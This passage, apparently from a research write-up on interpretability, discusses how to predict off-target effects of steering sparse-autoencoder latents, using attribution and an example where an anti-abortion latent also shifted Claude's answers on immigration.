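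His collateral count can include wanted effects as well as unwanted ones. For example, raising a bridge latent should also change later latents for San Francisco, and the count would include those changes. The edits were also small additions, so the results may not hold for a strong clamp.

None of the other methods has been shown to predict off-target effects, but attribution could be adapted to do so. Guo and colleagues used the log-probability of the correct answer as $F$, and the same formula works for any output with a gradient. The anti-abortion latent also shifted Claude's answers on immigration. To avoid this, Anthropic could have calculated an attribution for each topic and looked for latents with a large effect on abortion answers and a small one on immigration answers. Each additional output would require another backward pass per prompt. The researchers would still have to think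 of immigration beforehand, and the estimate would be reliable only for fairly small edits.
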